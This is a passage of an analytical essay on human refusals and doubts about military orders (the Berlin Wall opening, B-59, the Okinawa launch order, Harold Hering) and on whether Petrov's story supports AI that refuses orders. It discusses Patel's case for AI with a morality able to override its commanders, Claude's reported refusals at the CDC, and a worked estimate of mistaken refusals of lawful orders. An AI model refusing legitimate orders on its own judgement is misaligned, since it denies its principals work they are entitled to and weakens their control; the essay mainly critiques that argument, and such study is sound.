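For decades guards had standing instructions to stop escapes, by shooting if necessary, and at least 140 people died at the Wall. In April 1989, two months after guards killed the 20-year-old Chris Gueffroy, the leadership told guards to stop shooting at people trying to cross, except to protect their own lives. On 3 November Egon Krenz, the new head of state, signed an order that in principle banned the use of firearms in connection with demonstrations, because he feared that a large march in East Berlin the next day might head for the border.

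On the evening of 9 November Günter Schabowski, a member of the ruling Politburo, read out new travel rules at a press conference and said by mistake that they applied immediately. Thousands of people went to the crossing points. Harald Jäger, a lieutenant colonel in the Stasi, the secret police that ran passport control, was the senior officer on duty at Bornholmer Strasse. He telephoned his superiors repeatedly. They told him to hold the crowd back, and later to let the loudest people out and stamp their papers so that they could not return. This encouraged everyone else. At about 11.30 p.m., fearing that people would be crushed or that a panicking guard would fire, Jäger ordered his men to open the gates. Other crossings opened soon afterwards.

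Jäger disobeyed genuine instructions to control the crossing. He could see the facts for himself, and he opened it without permission because he thought that keeping it closed would be dangerous. That makes him a fair example of normative refusal, even if exhaustion and anger at his superiors played a part, and even though his government had just announced on television that people could leave. But he refused only to keep a gate shut. Nobody had told his men to shoot, and they followed his order to open it.

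Guards who did shoot in earlier years were prosecuted after reunification. One, who had fired on a man swimming across the Spree in 1972, argued that he was a private at the bottom of the chain of command and had been following orders and his country's law. The European Court of Human Rights upheld his conviction in 2001, holding that even a private could not rely on blind obedience to orders that flagrantly violated human rights and East Germany's own legal principles.

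## Doubts about the order itself

The guard who shot at the swimmer in the Spree could see that the man was only trying to leave. In other cases, a person has a genuine order, which Petrov never had, but discovers that something the commander assumed is untrue. He may agree with everything the commander wanted the order to achieve.

### Cancelling an attack on the wrong target

The laws of war require armed forces to stop in some of these cases. Under Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions, they must cancel or suspend an attack if "it becomes apparent that the objective is not a military one". They must also stop if the target turns out to have special protection, as a hospital does, or if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) notes that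 rules on the conduct of hostilities also exist as customary law, which covers civil wars too.

Article 57(2)(a) applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Article 57(2)(b) has no such wording, and lawyers generally take it to cover the pilot or gunner as well, who may be the only person able to see the target.

Suppose headquarters orders a pilot to bomb a barracks, and on his approach he sees children in the yard of what is plainly a school. The order is authentic, and it was lawful given what his commander knew when she issued it. The pilot stops at the first of the four questions, because the report that the building is a barracks is false. Bombing the school would now be unlawful too, but only because of what he has learned about the building. He would have bombed a real barracks, so his restraint is epistemic even though he did not carry out the order.

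He has not opposed his commander either. She was entitled to want the enemy's barracks destroyed, and bombing a school would not achieve that. She would presumably have turned back herself if she had been in the cockpit.

Doubts about excessive harm are harder to classify. Suppose the building really is a barracks but has a crowded market beside it. If the commander did not know about the market, the pilot has information she lacked. If she knew and judged the harm acceptable, the facts behind the order are sound and he disagrees with her judgement. He may not be able to tell from the air whether she knew, so he should ask her if he can.

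The article lets him suspend the attack, so he does not have to be certain before he pauses. Circling for ten minutes does little harm if the target is a building, but if it is a gun firing at his own side's troops, some of them could die. A nuclear missile crew can do little to carry out this duty, since it never sees its target and cannot recall a missile.

### Harold Hering's question

In 1973 Harold Hering, a US Air Force major who had flown rescue missions in Vietnam, was training to launch nuclear missiles. According to Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn’t Sane?*, he asked his teacher after class how he could know that a launch order "came from a sane president". He had assumed that some check prevented one man from ordering a launch on a whim.

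He had reason to ask, because Richard Nixon was then in the middle of the Watergate scandal. Slate's *An unsung hero of the nuclear age* (2011), by the journalist Ron Rosenbaum, describes Nixon telling dinner guests that he could leave the room and 70 million people would be dead in 25 minutes. Nixon's defence secretary, James Schlesinger, was reportedly worried enough to tell commanders to check with him about any unusual order from the president.

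The Air Force answered that Hering had no "need to know" how he could tell whether a launch order was lawful. He replied that he did need to know, "because I am a human being". The Air Force removed him from the class, and a board of inquiry recommended his discharge. He had been expecting promotion to lieutenant colonel. He appealed for two years without success, had to leave the service, and became a long-haul truck driver. Bunk describes his departure as forced retirement, which fits Hering's later reference to himself as a retiree.

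Hering never received a launch order, so none of the four questions stopped a launch in his case. His worry falls between the second question and the third. He could use the codes to confirm that an order came from the president, but not that the president was sane. An insane president's order could be authentic. It might even come from a competent authority in the legal sense, since a president keeps his powers until he gives them up, Congress removes him, or the vice president and cabinet declare him unable to serve. Hering wanted to know whether the order would be legitimate, but a full answer from the Air Force's lawyers might not have satisfied him.

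The president's sanity also matters to the first question, which may be the best reason to take Hering seriously. A crew underground cannot check a warning and has to trust that the president has done so. A sane president is unlikely to order a retaliatory strike without good evidence of an attack, so his order is strong evidence that one is under way. If a president is about as likely to give the order without an attack as during one, the crew learns almost nothing from it about whether missiles are coming.

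Like Petrov, Hering wanted better evidence, though about the president rather than the missiles. He asked for information, and he told the inquiry that he was not seeking to disobey a lawful order. He would apparently have gone on to serve if the Air Force had shown him that a second official had to confirm the president's fitness. People who compare the two officers sometimes call Petrov's resistance technical and Hering's moral, which is fair to Petrov, but Hering had not resisted anything.

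His reason for wanting it was certainly moral. American officers swear to support and defend the Constitution and, unlike enlisted soldiers, do not swear to obey the president. Hering thought he could not keep his oath if he turned the key without knowing whether the order was lawful. He also said that an officer must do what is right for the nation "despite any orders to the contrary", which does suggest he was prepared to refuse.

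The Air Force had some reason to worry about this. No launch officer can examine the president, so one who insisted on proof of the president's sanity would never launch, and his doubt would amount to a refusal. But Hering had asked what checks existed, and the Air Force could have discussed that without giving him a veto. Schlesinger's reported instruction was a crude check of the right kind. It could have worked in the Pentagon's war room, but was very unlikely to work for a launch crew.

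Hering later came close to normative refusal. When Rosenbaum found him again, more than 35 years after he asked his question in 1973, Hering agreed that nobody should turn a launch key under any circumstances, and said that perhaps he had not been "a good match" for the job. It would be unfair to assume that he already held that view when he asked the question.

### The torpedo on submarine B-59

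On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American warships were trying to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. They did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. In the popular story, the submarine's captain, Valentin Savitsky, wanted to fire the torpedo, and Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, saved the world by refusing to consent.

Documents from the time confirm the chase. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) includes American logs that record destroyers dropping practice depth charges as a signal to surface, and B-59 coming up that evening. A Soviet report from September shows plans to put one nuclear torpedo on each submarine in the group. But the submarine commanders' draft report from December 1962 (National Security Archive, 2022) mentions no incident on B-59. Everything known about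 an order to prepare the torpedo comes from men who spoke decades later, and they describe two different moments.

The first case took place aboard the Soviet submarine B-59. Vadim Orlov, who led its radio intelligence team, describes the hours before it surfaced in *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*. The batteries were nearly empty, the air was so bad that men on duty were fainting, and the explosions sounded like a sledgehammer hitting a metal barrel. By Orlov's account, Savitsky could not reach Moscow and ordered the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo to make it ready, shouting that the war might already have started. Savitsky then consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface. Orlov does not describe a vote or a refusal, or report anything that Arkhipov said. In 2002, according to Burr and Blanton, the commanders of the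 other submarines did not believe that Savitsky would have given such an order.

The second moment came after B-59 had surfaced. Ryurik Ketov, who had commanded one of those other submarines, described it to the Archive in 2012. American aircraft flew low over the submarine with searchlights on and guns firing. Savitsky thought the war had begun and called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo, but a signalman was blocking the stairway down from the conning tower. Arkhipov, still at the top, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back.

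Ketov was not on board. Two men who were, the torpedo officer Anatoly Leonenko and the navigator Viktor Mikhailov, also recalled Savitsky's order, but neither saw what happened on the tower. The accounts also disagree on how far the order went. The Archive says it never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo, while Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis* quotes Leonenko relaying it. In Peace News's summary of the historian Serhii Plokhy's version, Savitsky reaches the control room and aims at an American destroyer before Arkhipov shouts down to him to stop.

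Arkhipov would have been the best witness, but his account, *Vice-Admiral Vasili Arkhipov Presentation at the Conference on the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1997), leaves out both the nuclear torpedo and his own part. He says that the searchlights blinded Savitsky, who "physically could not give any orders", and that once Savitsky could see again, the plane was clearly firing past the submarine. Arkhipov was angry about a newspaper story that he thought defamed the navy, so he had a motive to play the incident down.

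In Engelsberg Ideas' *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the historian Sergey Radchenko says the story rests on "contradictory oral history". He agrees with a colleague who called the chance that Savitsky's actions would lead to nuclear war "exceedingly small". He seems right about the war, but several men who were on board remembered some order to ready the torpedo, and it would be odd if they had all invented it.

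On Ketov's account, the chain stopped at the first question. In a news report on the National Security Archive's site, Svetlana Savranskaya, who interviewed Ketov, gives Arkhipov's words as "calm down, look they are signalling, not attacking". Savitsky looked, and told the signalman to reply. The two men had disagreed about what the Americans were doing. A signal lamp would hardly have settled a disagreement about whether it was right to use a nuclear weapon. The reasons for the decision under water are unknown.

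The same news report says two other officers had to confirm a launch, so Arkhipov may well have had a veto. That does not show he used it, and Savitsky was not giving him an order.

Arkhipov quoted the battle instructions, which let a captain use conventional weapons if the navy commander ordered it or if someone attacked the submarine. So whether to fire "depended on how you read the situation". The rules for the nuclear torpedo are less clear. An earlier posting by the National Security Archive describes oral instructions to use it if an attack holed the hull. But on another submarine, B-130, the officer guarding the weapon told his captain that it could not be armed without permission from headquarters. Under either rule, Savitsky had no grounds to fire. Nothing in Arkhipov's talk suggests that he would have objected if the Americans had really been trying to sink them.

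### A launch order on Okinawa

John Bordne, a former US Air Force airman, says that a few hours into his shift on 28 October 1962 his crew received a mistaken order to launch nuclear missiles. *The Okinawa Missiles of October* (Tovish, 2015) gives his account in full. Eight crews on the Japanese island of Okinawa, then under American control, each had four cruise missiles. A major at the operations centre finished a routine radio broadcast with a string of code, and for the first time every part matched the codes Bordne's crew held.

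The launch officer, Captain William Bassett, was suspicious of the order. He believed that a launch order should come only at DEFCON 1, the highest level of American readiness for war, and as far as he knew, American forces were still at DEFCON 2. Three of his four targets were outside Russia, which made no sense to the crew in a confrontation with Moscow. They also reasoned that if an enemy had already struck Okinawa, they would have felt the explosions.

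Bassett pretended that the broadcast had been unclear and asked for it again. The major calmly repeated the same code. At another site, a lieutenant whose targets were all in Russia wanted to launch. Bassett told a colleague there to send two armed men to shoot the lieutenant if he tried to launch without Bassett's permission or a move to DEFCON 1. Bassett then telephoned the major and demanded that he either raise the DEFCON level or cancel the launch, and the major cancelled it.

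Almost all of this account comes from Bordne, who heard only one side of the telephone calls. Bassett died in 2011. In *U.S. Veterans Reveal 1962 Nuclear Close Call Dodged in Okinawa*, Ota and Rabson (2015) mention a second veteran who confirmed the account anonymously. There is no known record of the order or of the court martial that Bordne says the major later faced.

Other veterans reject the story. In *Near Nuclear Launch*, Mindling (2025), a former mechanic on the same type of missile, says he found no evidence that forces in the Pacific ever went to DEFCON 2, and that these missiles were on constant alert whatever the level. If so, the missing DEFCON 1 was less suspicious than Bassett supposed. Mindling also quotes a launch officer who served on Okinawa from 1965 and says that crews there had no launch keys and no information about targets. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because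 procedures may have changed in the three years after the alleged incident. In emails published by a veterans' group (Perkins and Tritten, 2015), Joe Perkins does not believe the story either, but he remembers code pouches and two launch keys on other versions of the missile. Mindling allows that something unusual may have happened that night and become exaggerated in memory.

Blair found Bordne's account plausible. He told Tovish's editors about two other occasions when American crews received real launch orders by mistake, one in 1967 and one in the early 1970s. The crews' checks did not validate the message in either case, whereas the checks on Okinawa did, if Bordne is right.

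Bassett's doubt, if Bordne describes it correctly, belongs to the second question. He thought the order had not come from anyone entitled to give it, although it had passed the test meant to prove that. Some of his evidence came from outside the message, such as the absence of explosions, but he used it to judge whether the message was genuine. The odd targets might also have given him a moral reason to stop, since he would have been killing people in countries that were not fighting. But he was willing to launch if the alert level was raised to DEFCON 1, so he was not refusing to launch under any circumstances. The story is too poorly supported to show how real crews behave, but it shows how someone could doubt an order without doubting a sensor or objecting to nuclear war.

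### When the commander already knows

An order usually rests on unstated assumptions. An order to bomb a barracks presupposes that the building is a barracks, and an order to retaliate presupposes an attack. If the assumption is false, a subordinate can decline to carry out the order without disagreeing morally with the person who gave it.

He must be right, however, that the order rests on a false belief and that his commander would not want the act without that belief. The pilot over the school can be fairly sure of both. The pilot over the market is sure that the civilians are there but does not know whether his commander has already taken them into account.

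Raz's account of authority supports the first pilot, because his commander does not know better than he does about a yard that only he can see. She may still know better about everything else, for instance that the school closed a month ago and the enemy's staff has moved in, bringing their families. He therefore has good reason to report what he sees before deciding, if there is time.

A commander's reply can also remove an officer's justification for holding fire. Suppose an officer holds fire because he thinks the bus in front of him is full of schoolchildren, and he radios this to headquarters, expecting it to withdraw the order. If headquarters replies that it knows about the children and wants the bus destroyed anyway, he can no longer hold back on the grounds that his commander is mistaken. He must either fire or refuse on the grounds that killing the children would be wrong, and the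 rule on manifestly unlawful orders would then require him to refuse. His earlier doubt doesn't show which he would do.

Repeating an order has this effect only if the commander has heard the objection. Bassett had told the major on Okinawa only that the reception was poor, so when the major read out the same code again, it did not show that he had thought about the missing alert. Bassett got a useful answer once he asked directly. A subordinate who suspects that his commander knows the facts may prefer not to ask, so that he can keep calling his refusal a doubt.

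Hering's insane president could fall on either side of this line, and the crew would receive the same valid codes in both cases. If he ordered the launch because he imagined that Soviet missiles were on their way, a crew that knew he was wrong could hold back without rejecting his aim of answering an attack. If he knew that nobody had attacked and wanted to kill 70 million people anyway, there would be no factual mistake for the crew to correct.

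## Whether Petrov's case supports AI that refuses orders

Patel wants AI soldiers that could refuse an order like the one Hering feared, and he offers Petrov as perhaps the best example of the good refusing can do. Other writers draw almost the opposite lesson from his case and want to keep machines away from such decisions. Which view is right depends on what Petrov did well.

### A contract dispute with the Pentagon

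Patel was writing in March 2026 about a dispute between Anthropic, the American maker of the AI model Claude, and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms for military users always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

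In the autumn of 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, which would cut it off from the military and its contractors, or use the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that the company could not "in good conscience" accept. On 27 February Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk.

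Two courts have since reached different results under different laws. In August 2026 the district court in California ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation of the company as a supply chain risk. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform some national-security functions. By then the Pentagon was about to move its classified AI work to other companies' models, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive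 Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree to do so, but it had not decided by 20 November.

Claude had not refused any military order. The district court described the two restrictions as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used the model. The only refusals by Claude that the court mentions happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic treated the refusals as a problem and worked to fix it.

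The company's two objections were also of different kinds. Anthropic told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, a doubt about the machine that better technology could remove. Anthropic had a similar worry about surveillance, since Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But it also argued that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible, and this objection would remain even if Claude worked perfectly.

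Patel says that as defence secretary he, like the Pentagon, would probably have turned down the deal, because a military cannot give a private company a "kill switch" over technology it depends on. He also looks beyond the dispute to a day when Claude might decide for itself that someone was using it against its values, and he admits that this could frighten the military even more. He hopes for a model that declines some military tasks by design, which is close to the fear that persuaded the appeals court.

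### Patel's argument

His argument can be set out in six steps:

1. AI systems may one day do nearly all the work of soldiers, police and officials.
2. Governments sometimes want terrible things done, and the law does not reliably stop them.
3. Some of the biggest catastrophes in history did not happen because people at the bottom refused to follow orders.
4. Petrov is perhaps the best example of such a refusal. (*The record does not support this premise.*)
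5. AI systems that always obey would remove this protection.
6. Therefore, AI systems need a robust morality of their own.

Patel supports the second premise with a good example. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the National Security Agency had secretly interpreted a law about "relevant" records as permission to collect practically every phone record in the United States. An AI that refused only illegal orders would have to rely on somebody's interpretation of the law, possibly the government's. *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, adds that much of the work would be so secret that the company could not mention an illegal request, let alone challenge it in court.

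The fourth premise is false because Petrov received no order to fire. Patel comes close to saying this when he writes that Petrov "judged it to be a false alarm". The third premise therefore loses most of its support, because Patel's only other example is the Berlin border guards, who had no order to shoot on the night the Wall opened.

That does not make the conclusion false. The third premise could still be true, and Patel could look for better examples. But he would also need to answer a problem he raises himself, that "one person's virtue is another person's misalignment". He suggests that each AI company should write its own constitution, a document setting out its models' values, and that users should choose between them. This could work for private customers, but a defence ministry would choose the model for its army, and it would presumably choose one that obeys orders.

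### The same night as an argument for human control

In Small Wars Journal's *Command and Control and AI, Oh My!* (2025), Christopher Heatherly, a retired US Army lieutenant colonel, imagines an AI in Petrov's place. It receives the same false report, treats it as real, and passes it on to a General Staff too far from the sensors to notice the error, and a nuclear war follows. Heatherly proposes "Petrov's Law", under which the final decision to take or preserve life must stay with humans, who can reason, empathise and understand the consequences.

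Heatherly explains the division of labour with an exercise he gave officer cadets, who had to solve some simple maths problems and then draw the Mona Lisa. The maths stands for control, the part of military work that follows rules and checklists, and he expects machines to do it better than people. The drawing stands for command, which requires judgement when important information is missing.

Petrov's work does not fit neatly on either side. He had to judge with information missing, but he was checking a warning, and Heatherly includes early warning among the control tasks that AI could improve. People several levels above Petrov made the final decision. In Heatherly's scenario those people are still human and still make that decision, so the Soviet Union destroys the world while obeying Petrov's Law. The scenario supports having a competent check on the evidence before it reaches the leaders.

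Schwartz and Horowitz use the story more narrowly, as evidence that automated warning systems fail. They worry that automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer too much, might lead the next officer in Petrov's position to believe the machine. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that Petrov had a single alarm and enough time to doubt it, whereas an officer with a modern AI system might face dozens of high-confidence alerts at once. This use of the story is much more faithful than Patel's, because it treats Petrov as a man who doubted a computer.

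It is less clear that the doubter has to be human. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* says that forty years of arms control scholarship drew the same lessons from Petrov's case, which were to keep humans in the loop and to protect the time between an alert and a response. The lesson about time is safer, because any check takes time, whether a person or a machine makes it. Human supervision can also fail. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) notes that American Patriot missiles shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 although people were supervising the systems. Petrov was useful because he knew the computer's weaknesses and had another source of evidence, and a second machine could have both.

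Governments may not want either kind of restraint. Schwartz and Horowitz studied nuclear threats in survey experiments on British members of parliament and the public. Participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia warned NATO not to intervene. The experiments gave some evidence, though not consistently, that people found a nuclear threat more credible or were more willing to give in to it if an automated system would carry it out. A leader who wanted to frighten an enemy might therefore prefer a machine that could not hold back for any reason.

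### What made the act praiseworthy

All these writers argue by analogy from Petrov to AI. In *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), the philosopher Paul Bartha sets out two conditions for arguing this way well. In the original case, the features that the two cases share must be clearly connected to the further feature that someone wants to infer. And the new case must not differ in a way that would break that connection.

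In one of Bartha's examples, a researcher in the 1930s noticed that a new drug, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, which scientists had previously seen only with morphine. The two drugs also had similar chemical structures. He guessed that meperidine would share morphine's narcotic effects, and it did. The guess was reasonable because a drug's structure strongly influences its effects, whereas a similarity in packaging would not have supported it.

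Bartha wrote mainly about science and mathematics, but his conditions for arguments by analogy also apply to praise. Anyone who argues that an AI would deserve the same credit as Petrov has to name the feature that earned it, and then check that the AI would have that feature.

Petrov may deserve praise because he correctly doubted the alarm, and that doubt led him to report a false alarm instead of an attack. An AI that refuses an order it accepts as well founded has no such doubt. An AI that checks warnings could have such doubts, but the analogy might still fail because Petrov's judgement was partly independent of the computer's. An AI trained on the computer's past output might learn its errors too. If every command post used the same model, they would all make the same mistake, whereas a second human officer might make a different one.

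People may also admire his courage under pressure. He told his superiors that their expensive new system was wrong while a siren sounded and his crew stared at him. An AI may have nothing to fear, so it isn't obvious that it can be brave, but it could still stand by its assessment when a general wants a different one. Petrov's courage mattered because it let an unwelcome judgement reach the people who needed it, so the quality that carries over to AI is honesty under pressure. The courage to disobey orders, by contrast, can serve bad purposes as easily as good ones. The Russian column that drove on to Pristina airfield, reportedly against an order to turn back, presumably needed courage too.

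Patel's argument would be strongest if Petrov had held back because he was unwilling to cause mass death, since an AI that refused to bomb a city would share that unwillingness. But nothing Petrov said connects his dread of starting a war with refusing a genuine order. That dread does not set him apart from other officers either. He thought that some of his colleagues would have raised the alarm. They would have done so because they believed the computer, and they presumably did not want to kill millions of people any more than he did.

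### The Petrov Day debate

Users of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, have argued for years about which of these features matters. They celebrate 26 September as Petrov Day, following a post by the forum's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, that asked readers to "take a minute to not destroy the world". In 2019 the organisers gave some users a button that they were not supposed to press, which would take down the forum's front page for a day.

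Some users found this an odd way to honour a man who had relied on his own judgement, especially if people left the button alone mostly because they feared what others would think. In *Petrov Day Retrospective 2021* (2021), a participant quotes the complaint that the ritual misses what is admirable about Petrov "by about a mile", and replies that the core of the story is about not pressing the metaphorical button. Petrov's closest equivalent to a button was the option of confirming the alarm. The ritual leaves out that confirming it would have been his duty if he had believed the attack was real.

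In 2023 the organisers asked users by private message which of four virtues was the most important. *Petrov Day Retrospective, 2023* (2023) gives the first 252 answers:

| Virtue | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding actions that noticeably increase the chance that civilisation is destroyed | 144 | 57% |
| Resisting social pressure | 56 | 22% |
| Accurately reporting what one believes | 27 | 11% |
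| Quickly getting one's bearings in a new situation | 25 | 10% |

The organisers had spent less than ten minutes on the options, and several users refused to answer. One complained that the winning option came first, was the longest, and followed an introduction that practically recommended it. Another thought that the day was only about not starting a nuclear war, and that the poll used Petrov to support other people's favourite causes. In any case, the question was about which virtue matters most, so the result is weak evidence of which one Petrov showed.

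A user who had voted for accurate reporting addressed that second question, arguing that Petrov believed the alarm was false and would otherwise have reported an attack. On this view, he neither refused to doom the world nor resisted social pressure. The person who had chosen the four virtues had heard a similar argument a week earlier, and agreed it was noteworthy that Petrov told his superiors what he thought.

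This minority view fits the evidence best, although if Petrov really put the odds at 50-50, calling the alarm "false" overstated his confidence. The same user added that the answer might be different for Arkhipov, but the little we know about the B-59 incident suggests that the outcome there also depended on doubt about the facts.

Members of the Effective Altruism Forum, who try to work out how to do the most good, have debated a similar question. One suggestion was that there is a virtue halfway between humility and pride, which is to recognise when one has better grounds for one's beliefs than the other side and to argue for those beliefs. This virtue describes Petrov well, because he knew things about the satellites that his superiors did not. It also explains when a subordinate should stop deferring on a question of fact, without implying that he should disobey.

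The organisers followed the 2023 poll with a small experiment. They told 181 users that their chosen virtue was in the minority, but that the first person from a minority to click a link could impose their virtue on everyone the following year. This was untrue for users who had chosen the most popular virtue. Thirty-one people clicked. One user who did not click had thought the message was quite likely false. Another commenter noted that people who believed it might have held back out of fairness to the majority. The organisers' figures count all 150 people who did not click together, so they do not separate doubt about the message from moral objection to acting on it.

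### The best defence of the comparison

Someone defending Patel could drop the false claim that Petrov refused an order to fire and argue instead that he had the character of a person who would. This is a fairer argument. Petrov may well have had the independence of mind that refusing requires, and several facts support this.

Petrov took a personal risk by trusting his own judgement over the computer's. Chatham House says his superiors reprimanded him for not following protocol, although the BBC attributes the reprimand to the logbook. An army of AIs in which none would take such a risk would be frightening. But judging the alarm was Petrov's job, so his decision doesn't show that he would have refused an order. An accountant who tells the board that its profits are imaginary also risks her career and deserves credit for it, but that doesn't suggest she would disobey a lawful instruction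 to close a factory.

Some of Petrov's statements were moral, such as his remark to GBH that he would not be the cause of a world war. But that remark explains only his reluctance to confirm a false alarm. It does not show what he would have done if he had believed an attack was real.

The defender can reply that this reluctance was itself a moral judgement, because the odds were even and his values had to decide the matter. This is the best argument for the comparison, and it is partly right. A machine that has to call alarms true or false also needs a threshold for action, which is a reason to want good values somewhere in the system. It isn't a reason for the machine to have values of its own that could override its principal's, because the country's leaders could set the threshold in advance, or the machine could report a probability and leave the decision to them. Having a threshold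 also isn't the same as refusing an order, since an officer who waits for a second sensor before acting has one too.

Finally, a completely obedient machine might have passed the alarm on without reporting any doubt, depending on its instructions. If it had been told to judge whether the alarm was real, obeying would have meant judging it, and a competent machine would have reported its doubts. If it had been told to confirm whatever the computer reported, as Petrov told the BBC he was, obedience would have produced a false confirmation. On that version of events, his case gives some support to machines that depart from a procedure when following it would defeat its purpose. Even so, the machine would be protecting its principals, the Soviet leaders, from a mistake they did not want to make, which was retaliating over a false alarm caused by sunlight.

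Training a machine to obey might also lead it to tell its commanders what they seem to want to hear, which would be a serious fault in a duty officer. The remedy is a machine that says so when it disagrees with them about the facts, and it could do this while obeying every order.

The argument from character also holds only if a person who doubts warnings will refuse orders. That was true of Hering, who started by asking for information and ended up thinking that nobody should ever turn a launch key. But Bassett, if Bordne's story is true, rejected a launch order that had passed every check and was still prepared to launch at DEFCON 1. Petrov thought the idea of a pacifist soldier absurd. Three men are too few to show how often the two traits occur together. Their characters would be a poor guide to machines anyway, since engineers could train an AI to doubt warnings without training it to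 refuse orders.

### How much of the credit comes from being right

If the five missiles had been real but Petrov had seen the same evidence, he would have had the same reasons to think the alarm was false. He would have told his superiors that it was, and the Russians would not have celebrated him afterwards.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel describes the puzzle behind this in *Moral Luck* (1976). Most people think nobody deserves praise or blame for things beyond their control, yet they constantly give both for results that depend partly on luck. In one of his examples, a lorry driver has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and he cannot stop in time, he will blame himself for the death. If no child appears, he will have only slight carelessness to blame himself for, although he behaved the same way. Nagel also discusses luck in the situations people face, since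 many people are never tested. Petrov had that kind of luck too, because he was standing in for a friend that night.

Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, an American officer, also doubted that a warning meant an attack, but he had the opposite luck to Petrov. On the morning of 7 December 1941 he was on duty at an air-warning centre in Hawaii when radar operators reported a large group of aircraft approaching. Tyler knew that American bombers were due from California, so he told the operators not to worry. The aircraft were Japanese, on their way to attack Pearl Harbor. Tyler had a sensible reason for his doubt, but his decision was not as good as Petrov's, because he had much less training for his post and did not check as carefully. That probably doesn't explain the whole difference between their reputations.

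Petrov deserves some credit regardless of luck, because his checks and reasoning would have been just as sensible if the missiles had been real. His 50-50 estimate implies that he could easily have been wrong. If it was well calibrated, half of all officers with the same evidence would be facing a real attack, and those who decided as he did would be mistaken. Their judgement would deserve the same praise as his, though they would probably not receive it.

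Nagel did not think the puzzle had a satisfactory solution, but it has a practical consequence for AI. A designer chooses how a machine will behave in thousands of cases, most of which nobody will hear about. Famous stories are a misleading sample of those cases because people remember them for their endings.

Stories of heroic refusals could be misleading, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that one military order in 10,000 is criminal, and that an AI refuses 90% of criminal orders but also mistakenly refuses 0.1% of lawful ones. Out of ten million orders, 1,000 are criminal, and the AI refuses 900 of them. It also refuses about 10,000 of the 9,999,000 lawful orders, or about 11 for every criminal order it refuses. This could still be worthwhile if the 900 were orders to commit massacres and the 10,000 were mostly for supply runs, but it would be a disaster if many of the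 mistakes left soldiers without cover under fire. A designer couldn't learn which of these to expect from a story about a heroic refusal, even a true one.

### Which conclusions Petrov can support

Petrov's case is more useful for some conclusions about AI than for others:

| Conclusion | Support from his case | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An AI that assesses warnings should report its doubts, even if it contradicts another system | Good, for a single case | This is what he did |
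| Somebody with separate evidence should check a warning before leaders act on it | Good, for a single case | He had reasons to doubt the alarm that the computer did not take into account |
| The person who checks the warning must be human | Weak | A machine might also have separate evidence and know the system's faults |
| A warning system needs good values behind its action threshold | Weak | It depends on his later memory that the odds were even |
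| An AI should depart from a procedure that defeats its own purpose | Weak | Sources disagree about whether he broke one |
| An AI should refuse a genuine order that it thinks is wrong | None | He never received such an order |

The last conclusion needs examples of people who understood their orders and refused them. Jäger, who opened a Berlin checkpoint against his instructions, is probably the best example discussed here, and Pfaff, the German major who stopped work on military software, is the clearest example of refusal on grounds of conscience. Neither prevented a nuclear war, so an argument based on them would be less dramatic than Patel's. Both also had help that an AI might lack. Jäger could see the crowd in front of him, and a court could decide whether Pfaff's refusal was justified.

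## Designing an AI that can doubt a warning or refuse an order

Petrov's doubt and Pfaff's conscience have separate parts, so an engineer could build either into a machine without the other.

### The parts of doubt

A machine that assesses warnings needs four things to doubt them usefully:

- a calibrated probability that the warning is real
- a check for data unlike its training data
- a way to request a second source
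- a way to report its doubts to a human

A machine is well calibrated if events it gives a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. Engineers can test this by checking its record. If it gave 200 flashes of light a 10% chance of being missile launches, about 20 should have been launches. Countries test missiles often enough to make such a record possible, and Petrov had watched many American tests on his monitors. But the record contains no nuclear attacks, so the machine should report the chance of a launch separately from the chance of an attack. It might put the chance of a launch at 98%, which its record could support, and the chance of an attack at 2%, which depends on starting odds that somebody chose.

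A program that is well calibrated on familiar data may still give poor estimates on unfamiliar data. If it was trained on launches and clouds, it will still classify a flash that resembles neither, sometimes with high confidence. A separate check can measure how far the new data lies from the training examples and attach a warning when the distance is large. In September 1983, a check like this might have flagged the rare alignment of the sun, the clouds and the satellite. That would have given the officers a reason to distrust the computer's highest reliability rating, although it would not have identified the flash as sunlight.

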